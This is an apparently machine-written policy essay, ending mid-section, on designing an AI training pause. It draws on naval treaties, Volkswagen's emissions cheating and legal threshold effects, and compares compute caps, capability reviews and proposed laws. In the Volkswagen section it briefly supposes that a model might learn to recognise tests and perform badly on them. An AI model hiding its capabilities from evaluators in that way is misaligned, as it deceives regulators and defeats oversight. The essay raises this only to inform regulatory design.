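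The negotiators needed a way to measure tonnage, so they defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and supplied, but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel helped navies that needed to cross oceans. The London treaty of 1930 applied the same method to all surface warships and defined displacement separately for submarines (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

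The limits on battleships largely worked. The signatories scrapped many ships and built very few new battleships until the mid-1930s. But the treaty set no total for cruisers, and all five navies began building them close to the upper limit of 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on totals for cruisers until 1930.

Navies also shifted their effort to the kinds of ship the treaty permitted. The treaty normally limited a carrier to 27,000 tons but let each country convert two existing battleship or battlecruiser hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. According to a U.S. Navy history, the signatories had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Twenty years later, carriers mattered more than battleships in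 the Pacific war, so the treaty had restrained the weapon that was about to lose importance. A limit on training compute could similarly push developers towards inference.

Japan exploited the boundaries between ship categories the most, as David Evans and Mark Peattie describe in *Kaigun* (1997), their study of the Japanese navy. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it out of the national total. The London treaty closed this loophole by counting carriers of any size. It also divided cruisers into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those without. Japan had nearly used up its allowance for cruisers with larger guns, so it built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns per ship. After leaving the treaty system, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

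A developer could similarly train a model just under a compute limit and keep a stronger version ready for when the limit ends. The warship took months in a dockyard to upgrade, but a developer with enough chips could begin the forbidden training on the day a pause expired.

Designing ships around a treaty's size limit also made some of them dangerous. The London treaty set no total for surface ships under 600 tons, and Japan tried to fit heavy guns and torpedoes into boats of about that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of its crew. If a compute limit counts work that doesn't improve capability, such as safety training, it might likewise encourage developers to skip that work.

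Some governments built ships heavier than they declared. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. The treaty provided for no inspections, and Britain got good evidence only in 1936. That year one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, stopped at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and dockyard staff could work out its displacement. The later treaties closed gaps in the categories but never fixed this problem. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

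### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

American law limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, to 0.07 grams per mile for the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold from 2009. To check compliance, a laboratory ran a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally at or below the limit.

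Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator retested them and found the update had helped very little. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software. In 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

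The emissions test failed because it was so precise. Its fixed sequence made it fair to every manufacturer and easy to repeat, but also allowed software to recognise it. American law backed its numerical limit with a standard that banned "defeat devices", which the regulations define as devices that weaken emission controls in conditions a driver may reasonably expect to meet in normal use. So Volkswagen couldn't argue that passing the test was enough, and Congress didn't have to pass a new law to punish the company.

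A week after its notice, the agency told manufacturers it would add tests under other driving conditions. The European Union began requiring more realistic road tests for new models in 2017, but at first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because the instruments used there were less exact.

A capability limit gives an AI developer the same incentive Volkswagen had, because the developer wants a low score in the test and a strong model in use. Regulators could respond with unannounced tests and a general ban on hiding capabilities, but AI is harder to police. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software, and investigators could find code, emails and witnesses. A model might learn to recognise tests and do badly on them without anyone at the company intending it, and a law that punishes deliberate cheating wouldn't cover that case.

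The researchers, like anyone else, could also get a Volkswagen and drive it without asking the company, whereas AI inspectors would have to ask the developer for access to a model before its release.

### Firms with 49 employees

Economists have used French labour law to measure how firms respond to a threshold. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it takes on extra duties, such as sharing profits with its workers and following a costlier procedure for large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

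From the shape of this drop, they estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the loss in the main estimate therefore depends on an assumption about wages, but the bunching is visible in the data without any model.

Some firms may have had more employees than they reported. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy and colleagues at France's Institut des politiques publiques compared firms' self-reported headcounts with payroll records and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the bunching. If an inspector found many AI training runs declared at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25, she would also have to determine whether developers had kept their runs below the limit or miscounted, and chip records would help her do so, as payroll records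 did in France.

Firms changed their behaviour, or at least their paperwork, to avoid a cost of around 2%. A ban is a far stronger deterrent, so AI developers would probably cluster even more just below a compute limit. This is another reason to set the limit well below the point of danger.

### Where AI training differs

Nuclear tests send waves through the ground that other countries can record. Warships spend years in shipyards, and poison leaves traces in a victim's blood that several laboratories can analyse independently. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but its electricity use and heat don't reveal whether it is training a model. The naval treaty is therefore a better guide to counting chips than to monitoring how they are used. Even for counting, the precedent is discouraging, because other countries learned more about the *Gorizia* from an accident at sea than from fourteen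 years of official declarations.

Earlier regulators also had more time. The kiloton limit served a purpose from 1976 to 1990 despite disputed measurements, because a kiloton is the same amount of energy every year and only its military importance changed. Adding Novichoks to a list took 600 days, and a frontier developer can replace its best model several times in that period.

The small number of frontier developers ought to help, because small groups can negotiate details that a large conference can't. The test ban had two parties and the naval treaty five, compared with 193 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union waited until 1988 to exchange the test data that would have improved their yield estimates, because the original protocol required the exchange only on ratification. Parties to an AI pause could avoid that delay by handing over complete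 records of a few past training runs before the pause begins, so that inspectors can check their methods against known totals.

The two governments could also tolerate small errors. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned that an occasional test slightly above 150 kilotons would give the Soviet Union little military advantage, and that inspectors would notice a long series of them. But an AI developer might need only one run to produce a model that it can copy and keep. Allowing one or two slight breaches a year would be reasonable if the compute limit were set a hundredfold below the level suspected to be dangerous, but not if it were set just below that level.

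## How do proposed laws combine compute triggers with capability review?

Several AI laws and proposals combine a compute trigger with a capability review. The trigger is an amount of training compute that starts a duty or a review but doesn't settle whether the law forbids the training. In the review, a named body assesses what a model can do or is likely to be able to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention is similar in that it uses lists of chemicals to direct its inspectors and a general prohibition to decide what counts as a weapon. MIRI's draft treaty combines a trigger with review on a small scale by requiring the treaty body's approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

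A combined definition uses both a compute threshold and a judgement of capability. The proposals differ mainly in what happens when a model exceeds the threshold and in whether the law can still apply to a model below it.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, not what to do about them. Compute suits the first decision because developers can measure it early and for every model. To decide whether a particular model is acceptable, a regulator needs to know how dangerous it is, and two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in their abilities and safeguards. Heim and Koessler therefore argued that passing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment. The results would help determine which safety measures the developer must take.

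Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who called compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, likewise didn't want it to decide whether a model is acceptable.

In the earlier cost example, which uses invented figures, reviewing ten frontier models at $1.5 million each and 1,000 smaller ones at $50,000 each costs $65 million. With a filter, inspectors count the compute of all 1,010 models for $5 million, and experts review only the ten frontier models for another $15 million. This saves $45 million, but the review would miss any dangerous model among the smaller 1,000.

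Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a law of this kind, modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the government found the risks unacceptable in light of the tests, it could "block or deter" the model's deployment.

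Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes a proposed law that would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both financial limits could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without ever having to test it under this law. A large company could also avoid the tests for a model by training it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

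A government that can block a model can prevent its release, while one that can only deter leaves the choice to the developer and fines it afterwards. Like liability, those fines cannot undo irreversible harm. Anthropic suggested civil penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. It also suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it later.

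Any filter needs people who can do the review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a framework OpenAI published the same month "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Suppose a law makes tests compulsory from January, but the evaluators aren't ready until June. The law should specify whether developers can release untested models in the meantime. If they can't, it imposes a five-month pause on releases that its drafters may not have intended.

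The June proposal would have given the government power over deployment, so it would not have worked as a pause on training. A company could have finished training a model that it would never be allowed to release. But Amodei said stronger measures might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block training itself, as well as internal use or release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his second proposal would have companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He now preferred capability thresholds to compute caps. Regulators would stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values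 for them.

The November proposal still filters, but by type of company, since it would apply only to frontier developers. For those developers, capability decides the outcome. Because regulators could act before training, they would have to rely on the kind of forecast that OpenAI was unable to make for Astra. They would also rely on the company's own risk assessment. The blogger thezvi welcomed a requirement to audit these assessments, but asked who would do it and doubted that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

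### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses compute as more than a filter. Among general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, it places stricter duties on those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

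The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. This presumption is rebuttable, so the stricter duties apply unless the developer persuades the Commission that they shouldn't. Under a filter, by contrast, the regulator has to find something wrong with the model before acting.

Article 52 sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. A developer that has planned its compute can know this before training ends.
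2. The developer may submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

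The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The Commission can also consider how many businesses and individuals use the model, and presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex has no formula for combining the criteria. It resembles the list of factors in Diver's third rule for pilots, but lacks the tables that would have made the answer predictable.

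Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and it performs far below the current frontier. The developer can present the test results and ask the Commission to remove the model from the class. If another developer distills a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best models available, the presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission can designate the model once it learns what the model can do.

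The term "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the same abilities may no longer qualify once newer models improve. This suits a law that puts extra duties on the strongest models. It is a poor fit for a pause aimed at a fixed danger, because a model that can shut down a power grid is still dangerous when a newer model can do it faster.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the cumulative total. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A hospital that fine-tunes a model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, using another 2 × 10^22, pushes the total over 10^25. But it generally wouldn't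 take on those duties, because it used only about 0.2% of the original compute.

A model in the class is legal, but its developer has to test it, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a model is wrongly presumed to belong in the class, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing. Under a pause that copied the presumption, the same mistake could cancel a training run, and the developer would have to rebut the presumption before the model existed.

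### A compute pause and a capability ban in one bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders announced on 3 September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The pause reportedly covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold adjusted every year. The sponsors' summary gives no compute figure and refers only to "advanced AI development".

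The permanent ban depends on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds people at mental work across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

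Either prohibition can apply without the other. A run above the compute figure has to stop even if the model would be harmless, and a superintelligence is illegal however little compute it took. Under the EU presumption, a developer can use evidence about capability to avoid the consequences of high compute. The sponsors mention no such exception to the pause in their summary.

The bill would also move from a compute limit to agency review over time. At first, if the reported figure is right, a compute rule would stop most frontier training. The pause would end once the agency had its own rules and review process, and the agency would then judge models under those rules. Schuett and colleagues recommended roughly the reverse, starting mainly with principles and adding rules as regulators learned more. The bill's order makes sense for irreversible harm because the compute rule holds developers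 back while the agency hires people who can judge capability. However, the agency would have fewer new models to learn from.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the word suggests. Bostrom's definition requires greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain, whereas the bill's requires only that a system match human performance across a broad range of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that matches people at most mental work. If he was right, Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement, might already have been a superintelligence under the bill.

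Whether a model meets the definition would depend on the people and tasks chosen for comparison. "Human" performance could mean that of an average adult or a leading expert, and "a broad range" could mean twenty kinds of office work or nearly everything people do. The phrase "can easily be modified" usefully covers a model that could gain the forbidden abilities through one cheap round of fine-tuning, but someone must decide what counts as easy.

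In a statement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders described his target as "systems that humanity cannot fully control", which are different from systems that match human performance. The first part of the bill's definition would ban a model that does most office work as well as a person, even if it obeys every instruction, but not a narrower model that excels only at hacking and is hard to stop. The second part would cover the hacking model only if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

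Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), defines superintelligence somewhat more narrowly. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the system also has to be able to operate autonomously for long periods. That would probably exclude a model that answers difficult questions well but loses track of a project after a day.

### Penalties and states of mind

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a person who attempts to violate or circumvent the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the bill also covers what to do with a forbidden model once it exists, which a ban on training alone would not.

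The sponsors' summary doesn't specify the state of mind required for a prison sentence. When a criminal statute doesn't specify one, American courts often require knowledge anyway. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a man knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun, partly because the possible sentence was severe. Similarly, if an AI statute didn't specify a state of mind, prosecutors might have to prove that a developer knew about the abilities that made its model a superintelligence. A developer would seldom know about those abilities before training.

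The word "attempts" could help prosecutors here. An attempt in American criminal law generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards committing it, but not success. If a company announced that it was building a superintelligence and then began a training run for that purpose, prosecutors could argue that it had attempted the crime before the model existed. This argument wouldn't work against a company that honestly expected its model to stay below the line, even if it was wrong.

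### How the designs treat the same model

The table compares how the laws would apply to three hypothetical models, all trained by a large company. The Sanders and Casar column assumes the reported figure of 10^25 operations.

| Model | Anthropic's June filter | EU presumption | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, no other abilities | The company must test it but can probably release it | Outside these rules, because it isn't a general-purpose model | The pause stops the run |
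| Distilled coding model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, able to break into well-defended networks | No compulsory tests | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it | The pause doesn't apply, and the permanent ban applies only if the model counts as a superintelligence |
| Flagship model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as good as experts at most office work | The company must test it, and the government can block or deter its release | The stricter duties apply unless the developer rebuts the presumption | The pause stops the run, and the permanent ban probably applies too |

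The distilled coding model is the hardest case for all three. It falls below the compute threshold in Anthropic's filter, so it never gets reviewed. The Commission can act on it, but only by imposing duties. The Sanders and Casar bill has the heaviest penalties, but it might not cover the model, because the ability to break into networks isn't human-level performance across a broad range of tasks.

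A compute rule can also be limited to general-purpose models. The AI Act does this, so its compute rule doesn't cover the weather model. Deciding whether a model is general-purpose takes some judgement, but the developer usually knows the answer before training, when it rarely knows whether the model will have dangerous abilities. The Sanders and Casar bill could use the same distinction to exempt most scientific models, although a specialised model that designs toxins would also be exempt.

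### Who may revise the compute figure

A compute trigger goes out of date just as a compute limit does, so a combined definition needs a procedure for changing it. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of EU regulation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

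S. 2938 has the opposite default, because its compute threshold stays the same unless Congress approves a change. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025 to make developers take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The text published by the U.S. Congress defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The energy secretary may propose a new definition by rule, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), but Congress has to approve it, as Congress Docket notes in its summary.

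The American wording has two advantages over the EU's. It includes integer operations, which closes the loophole for calculations with whole numbers. It also lets the secretary propose a new definition, not just a new number, so she could replace compute with a capability test if compute stopped being a useful measure.

S. 2938 sets its trigger at 10^26, ten times the EU's 10^25. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a fixed trigger of 10^25 would become as loose as a trigger of 10^26 is today in about 15 months. At a threefold yearly gain, it would take slightly over two years. In the long run, the choice between these two figures therefore matters less than whether anyone can change them quickly. The EU procedure allows faster changes, although the Commission still needs time to collect evidence and write the act.

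The Sanders and Casar bill reportedly adjusts its compute threshold every year. If this worked as intended, it would limit drift to one year's improvement, which is still a factor of six if the yearly gain is sixfold. The adjustment would have to lower the threshold, because raising it to follow the frontier would add to the drift.

### A waiting period before a model helps to build its successor

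When a law uses a compute threshold as a filter, the threshold determines which models are covered, and someone then judges what happens to them. With a waiting period, someone judges which models must wait, but the wait is a fixed number of days.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. According to Diario TI, Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period, and companies could use the new model for safety work in the meantime.

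Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment that for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

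Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, since the commitment is voluntary. Diario TI reports that under the proposed law, the agency can extend the wait and sets the capability thresholds used elsewhere in the proposal, but it doesn't report who decides whether a new model is "much more capable". The agency would be the obvious choice, because a company that made this decision could avoid the wait by calling its new model an update.

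A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If "much more capable" means a 50% gain on some index, four successive models that each gain 15% would together gain 75% without triggering the wait, provided the agency compared each with its immediate predecessor. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period. The third model would then trigger the wait, with a gain of 52%.

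If the agency has to make a finding before the wait begins, the finding could take longer than the wait. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The law could instead start the wait automatically for every new frontier model and let the company ask the agency to end it early. That would work like the European presumption, with a newly trained model as the trigger.

The law also needs to define when the waiting period starts. The end of training isn't always obvious, because a developer may go on post-training a model for months, as OpenAI did with Astra. A 14-day period that begins "after training" also doesn't clearly stop a developer from using a half-trained checkpoint for research before training ends. A stricter wording would forbid such use from the first checkpoint that passes the capability threshold until the waiting period ends.

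The exemption for safety work requires inspectors to judge the work's purpose. A model that finds errors in training code may make the next model safer, but may also make it more capable. An inspector who sees only that engineers used the model to edit code can't tell which they intended. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in every frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would have a better chance of telling because they could read the project's plans and messages.

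A waiting period doesn't stop all research, because staff can keep using older models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These estimates depend heavily on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself.

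### Altman and Brockman's evolving limit

A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman published the company's proposal for limits on superintelligence. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the limits are meant to change over time.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes a proposed limit on how far AI can surpass people. A developer that reaches a capability threshold would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The limit would rise as people became more capable and as safety techniques improved. Developers would assess where they stand using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki recommended, along with other evaluations. The first threshold should concern whether people can still oversee what the models do.

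Perplexity would give developers an early and fairly objective warning, much as a compute trigger does, but deciding whether to let them continue would require judgement about safeguards. In one milestone Pachocki suggested, developers would need an alternative to the current practice of reading a model's reasoning steps for signs of bad behaviour (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). Somebody would have to decide whether the alternative worked well enough. Exame also notes that the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, was an extrapolation and not the limit he wanted companies to adopt.

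Under this arrangement, a company pauses at the threshold until its safeguards are adequate, whether that takes a week or ten years. Amodei's capability thresholds work similarly, and according to Diario TI he welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure. But Amodei wants a law under which a public agency sets the thresholds, while Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on standards and give governments no specific role. Their essay doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance, or specify a penalty for breaking the agreement.

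Altman and Brockman had reason to want common standards. When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, it put itself at a competitive disadvantage and couldn't tell whether its rivals were also slowing down. Common standards without verification would solve only part of that problem, because OpenAI would know what its rivals had promised but would have to trust their perplexity scores and their assessments of their own safeguards.

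### What is law so far

Of these designs, only the European presumption is in force. The two American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh, 2026), but President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Casar was still promoting the ban on 30 November, when he wrote that "laws are better" than blog posts in response to Amodei's essay.

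Amodei's November proposal is an outline without bill text. He said that getting as much of it as possible into law would be one of his top priorities, and he wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted Amodei's promise to prioritize them. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block a model to cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

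Amodei's essay would let regulators stop a training run because its risk was unacceptable, even if any harm was a year away. Because the October draft uses the word "imminent", regulators would probably have to wait until the model existed and somebody was about to misuse it. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support the bill.

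## Do combined definitions keep the advantages of both?

Ideally, a combined definition would stop dangerous training, allow the rest, and let most developers know whether a training run is allowed before they spend money on it. The table shows how five hypothetical training runs fare under a simple cap of 10^25 FLOP, the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, a capability standard with no compute figure, and a compute trigger of 10^25 FLOP with a capability review.

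The capability standard here forbids training a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help or that, in the words of Sanders and Casar's bill, "can easily be modified" to do so. Under the compute trigger, a training run above 10^25 FLOP can't start until reviewers have checked it against the same standard.

| Run | 10^25 cap | MIRI's draft | Capability standard | 10^25 trigger with review |
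|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden unless negotiators add an exemption | Allowed | Allowed after a short review |
| Efficient general model with the dangerous ability, 8 × 10^24 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, if anyone knows in time | Allowed without review |
| Post-training of an existing frontier model, 5 × 10^23 | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
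| Large general model with no new ability, 2 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless existing models already have the ability | Needs review, result uncertain |
| Model trained on a stronger model's outputs, 10^23 | Allowed under most counting rules | Needs approval | Unclear | Allowed without review under most counting rules |

### Reading the table

Both fixed limits forbid the weather model, though it is harmless, because it uses three times the compute that the cap allows and 30 times what MIRI's draft allows. Weather forecasting isn't among the exemptions that MIRI suggests, but negotiators could add it. The capability standard allows the run because a model that predicts air pressure can't attack a network, and nobody could easily train it to. Under the trigger, reviewers mainly have to check that the training data are weather records.

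The efficient general model is the one every definition should forbid. The cap allows it, but MIRI's draft forbids it because it uses eight times the draft's limit. The capability standard also forbids it, but the developer may learn what the model can do only after training it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Under the trigger, nobody reviews the run, even though reviewers would have asked the right question.

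Only MIRI's draft gives a clear answer for the post-training run, which uses five times the draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Under the cap, the answer depends on the counting rule. If the law counts each run separately, this one uses a twentieth of the limit. If the law adds up all of a model's training, a frontier model already over 10^25 FLOP can't lawfully be trained further. Whether the trigger applies also depends on the counting rule.

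It is unclear whether the capability standard forbids this run, but for a different reason. The answer depends on what the post-training adds, and perhaps nobody knows that yet. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the run would cost roughly half a million dollars. If it gave the model the dangerous ability, a prosecutor could argue that the original model could "easily be modified" and was therefore illegal before anyone post-trained it.

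The table stipulates that the large general model can do nothing that existing models can't, but both fixed limits still forbid it. The capability standard allows it if existing models lack the dangerous ability and forbids it if they have it, even though one more such model may add little danger. Under the trigger, the result is uncertain because the reviewers don't know what the model will be able to do. To approve a run at 20 times the trigger, they would have to believe before training that it will produce no new ability, and they might well refuse.

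The model trained on a stronger model's outputs uses a hundredth of the compute that the cap allows. Counting the compute that the stronger model used to write the text might still leave the total under the cap. In the earlier example of synthetic data, writing a trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would bring the total to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The run would exceed the cap and the trigger only if the law also counted the compute used to train the stronger model. MIRI's draft requires approval, which the treaty body can refuse. Whether the capability standard forbids the new model depends on whether it has learned the dangerous ability from the stronger one.

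If a trigger with review and a cap use the same compute figure, the trigger can forbid only runs that the cap would also forbid. Reviewers would allow the weather model, but the efficient model would still escape review, and reviewers may clear a dangerous run that the cap would have stopped. The main reason to prefer a trigger is that lawmakers can set it lower than they could set a cap, since most harmless runs above it would be delayed only by the review.

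### Adding up the mistakes

We can compare definitions by the losses from their mistakes:

expected loss = (dangerous runs allowed × H) + (harmless runs forbidden × B)

Here H is the harm from one dangerous run, B is the benefit lost when the law stops a harmless one, and the numbers of runs are averages.

Suppose developers propose 100 runs. Twenty are above 10^25 FLOP, and four of those are dangerous. The other 80 are between 10^24 and 10^25, and two of those are dangerous. Reviewers miss 20% of the dangerous runs they examine and wrongly stop 10% of the harmless ones. B is $1 billion for every run. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out administrative costs and evasion. In the capability standard's row, reviewers examine every run before it starts.

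| Definition | Dangerous runs allowed | Harmless runs forbidden | Loss if H is $100 billion | Loss if H is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 cap | 2 | 16 | $216 billion | $36 billion |
| MIRI's ban above 10^24 | 0 | 94 | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| Capability standard | 1.2 | 9.4 | $129 billion | $21 billion |
| 10^25 trigger with review | 2.8 | 1.6 | $282 billion | $30 billion |

MIRI's ban is the best of the four if a dangerous run does $100 billion of harm, but the worst if it does $10 billion. The trigger with review is the worst at $100 billion and second best at $10 billion. Compared with a cap at the same figure, the trigger allows 14.4 more harmless runs but also 0.8 more dangerous ones, so it beats the cap only when the harm from a dangerous run is less than 18 times the benefit of a harmless one.

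Reviewers' accuracy matters too. With H at $100 billion, the capability standard would beat MIRI's ban if reviewers missed fewer than 14% of dangerous runs. The trigger would beat the 10^25 cap only if they missed fewer than 4%.

The ranking also depends on how much compute the dangerous runs use. If none of the 80 smaller runs were dangerous and H were $100 billion, the 10^25 cap would lose only $16 billion, compared with $82 billion for the trigger, $90 billion for the capability standard and $96 billion for MIRI's ban. These assumptions might hold in the first months of a pause. As training methods improve, dangerous runs become possible with less compute, and the cap no longer has the smallest loss.

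People who disagree about a pause often disagree about H and B. Scher and colleagues write that bans are rarely the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence because it could cause human extinction. If H is that large, a ban with a low enough compute limit is better than a review with any realistic rate of missed dangers. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

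In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. They also worry that a new regulator could be misused to concentrate power in a few companies. The formula leaves out this risk because the risk comes from having the regulator and wouldn't shrink if every decision about a training run were correct.

### Stopped unless cleared, or allowed unless blocked

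A law with a trigger and a review also needs a default for when the reviewers are still deciding or never decide. The law can stop a run unless the reviewers clear it, or allow the run unless they block it.

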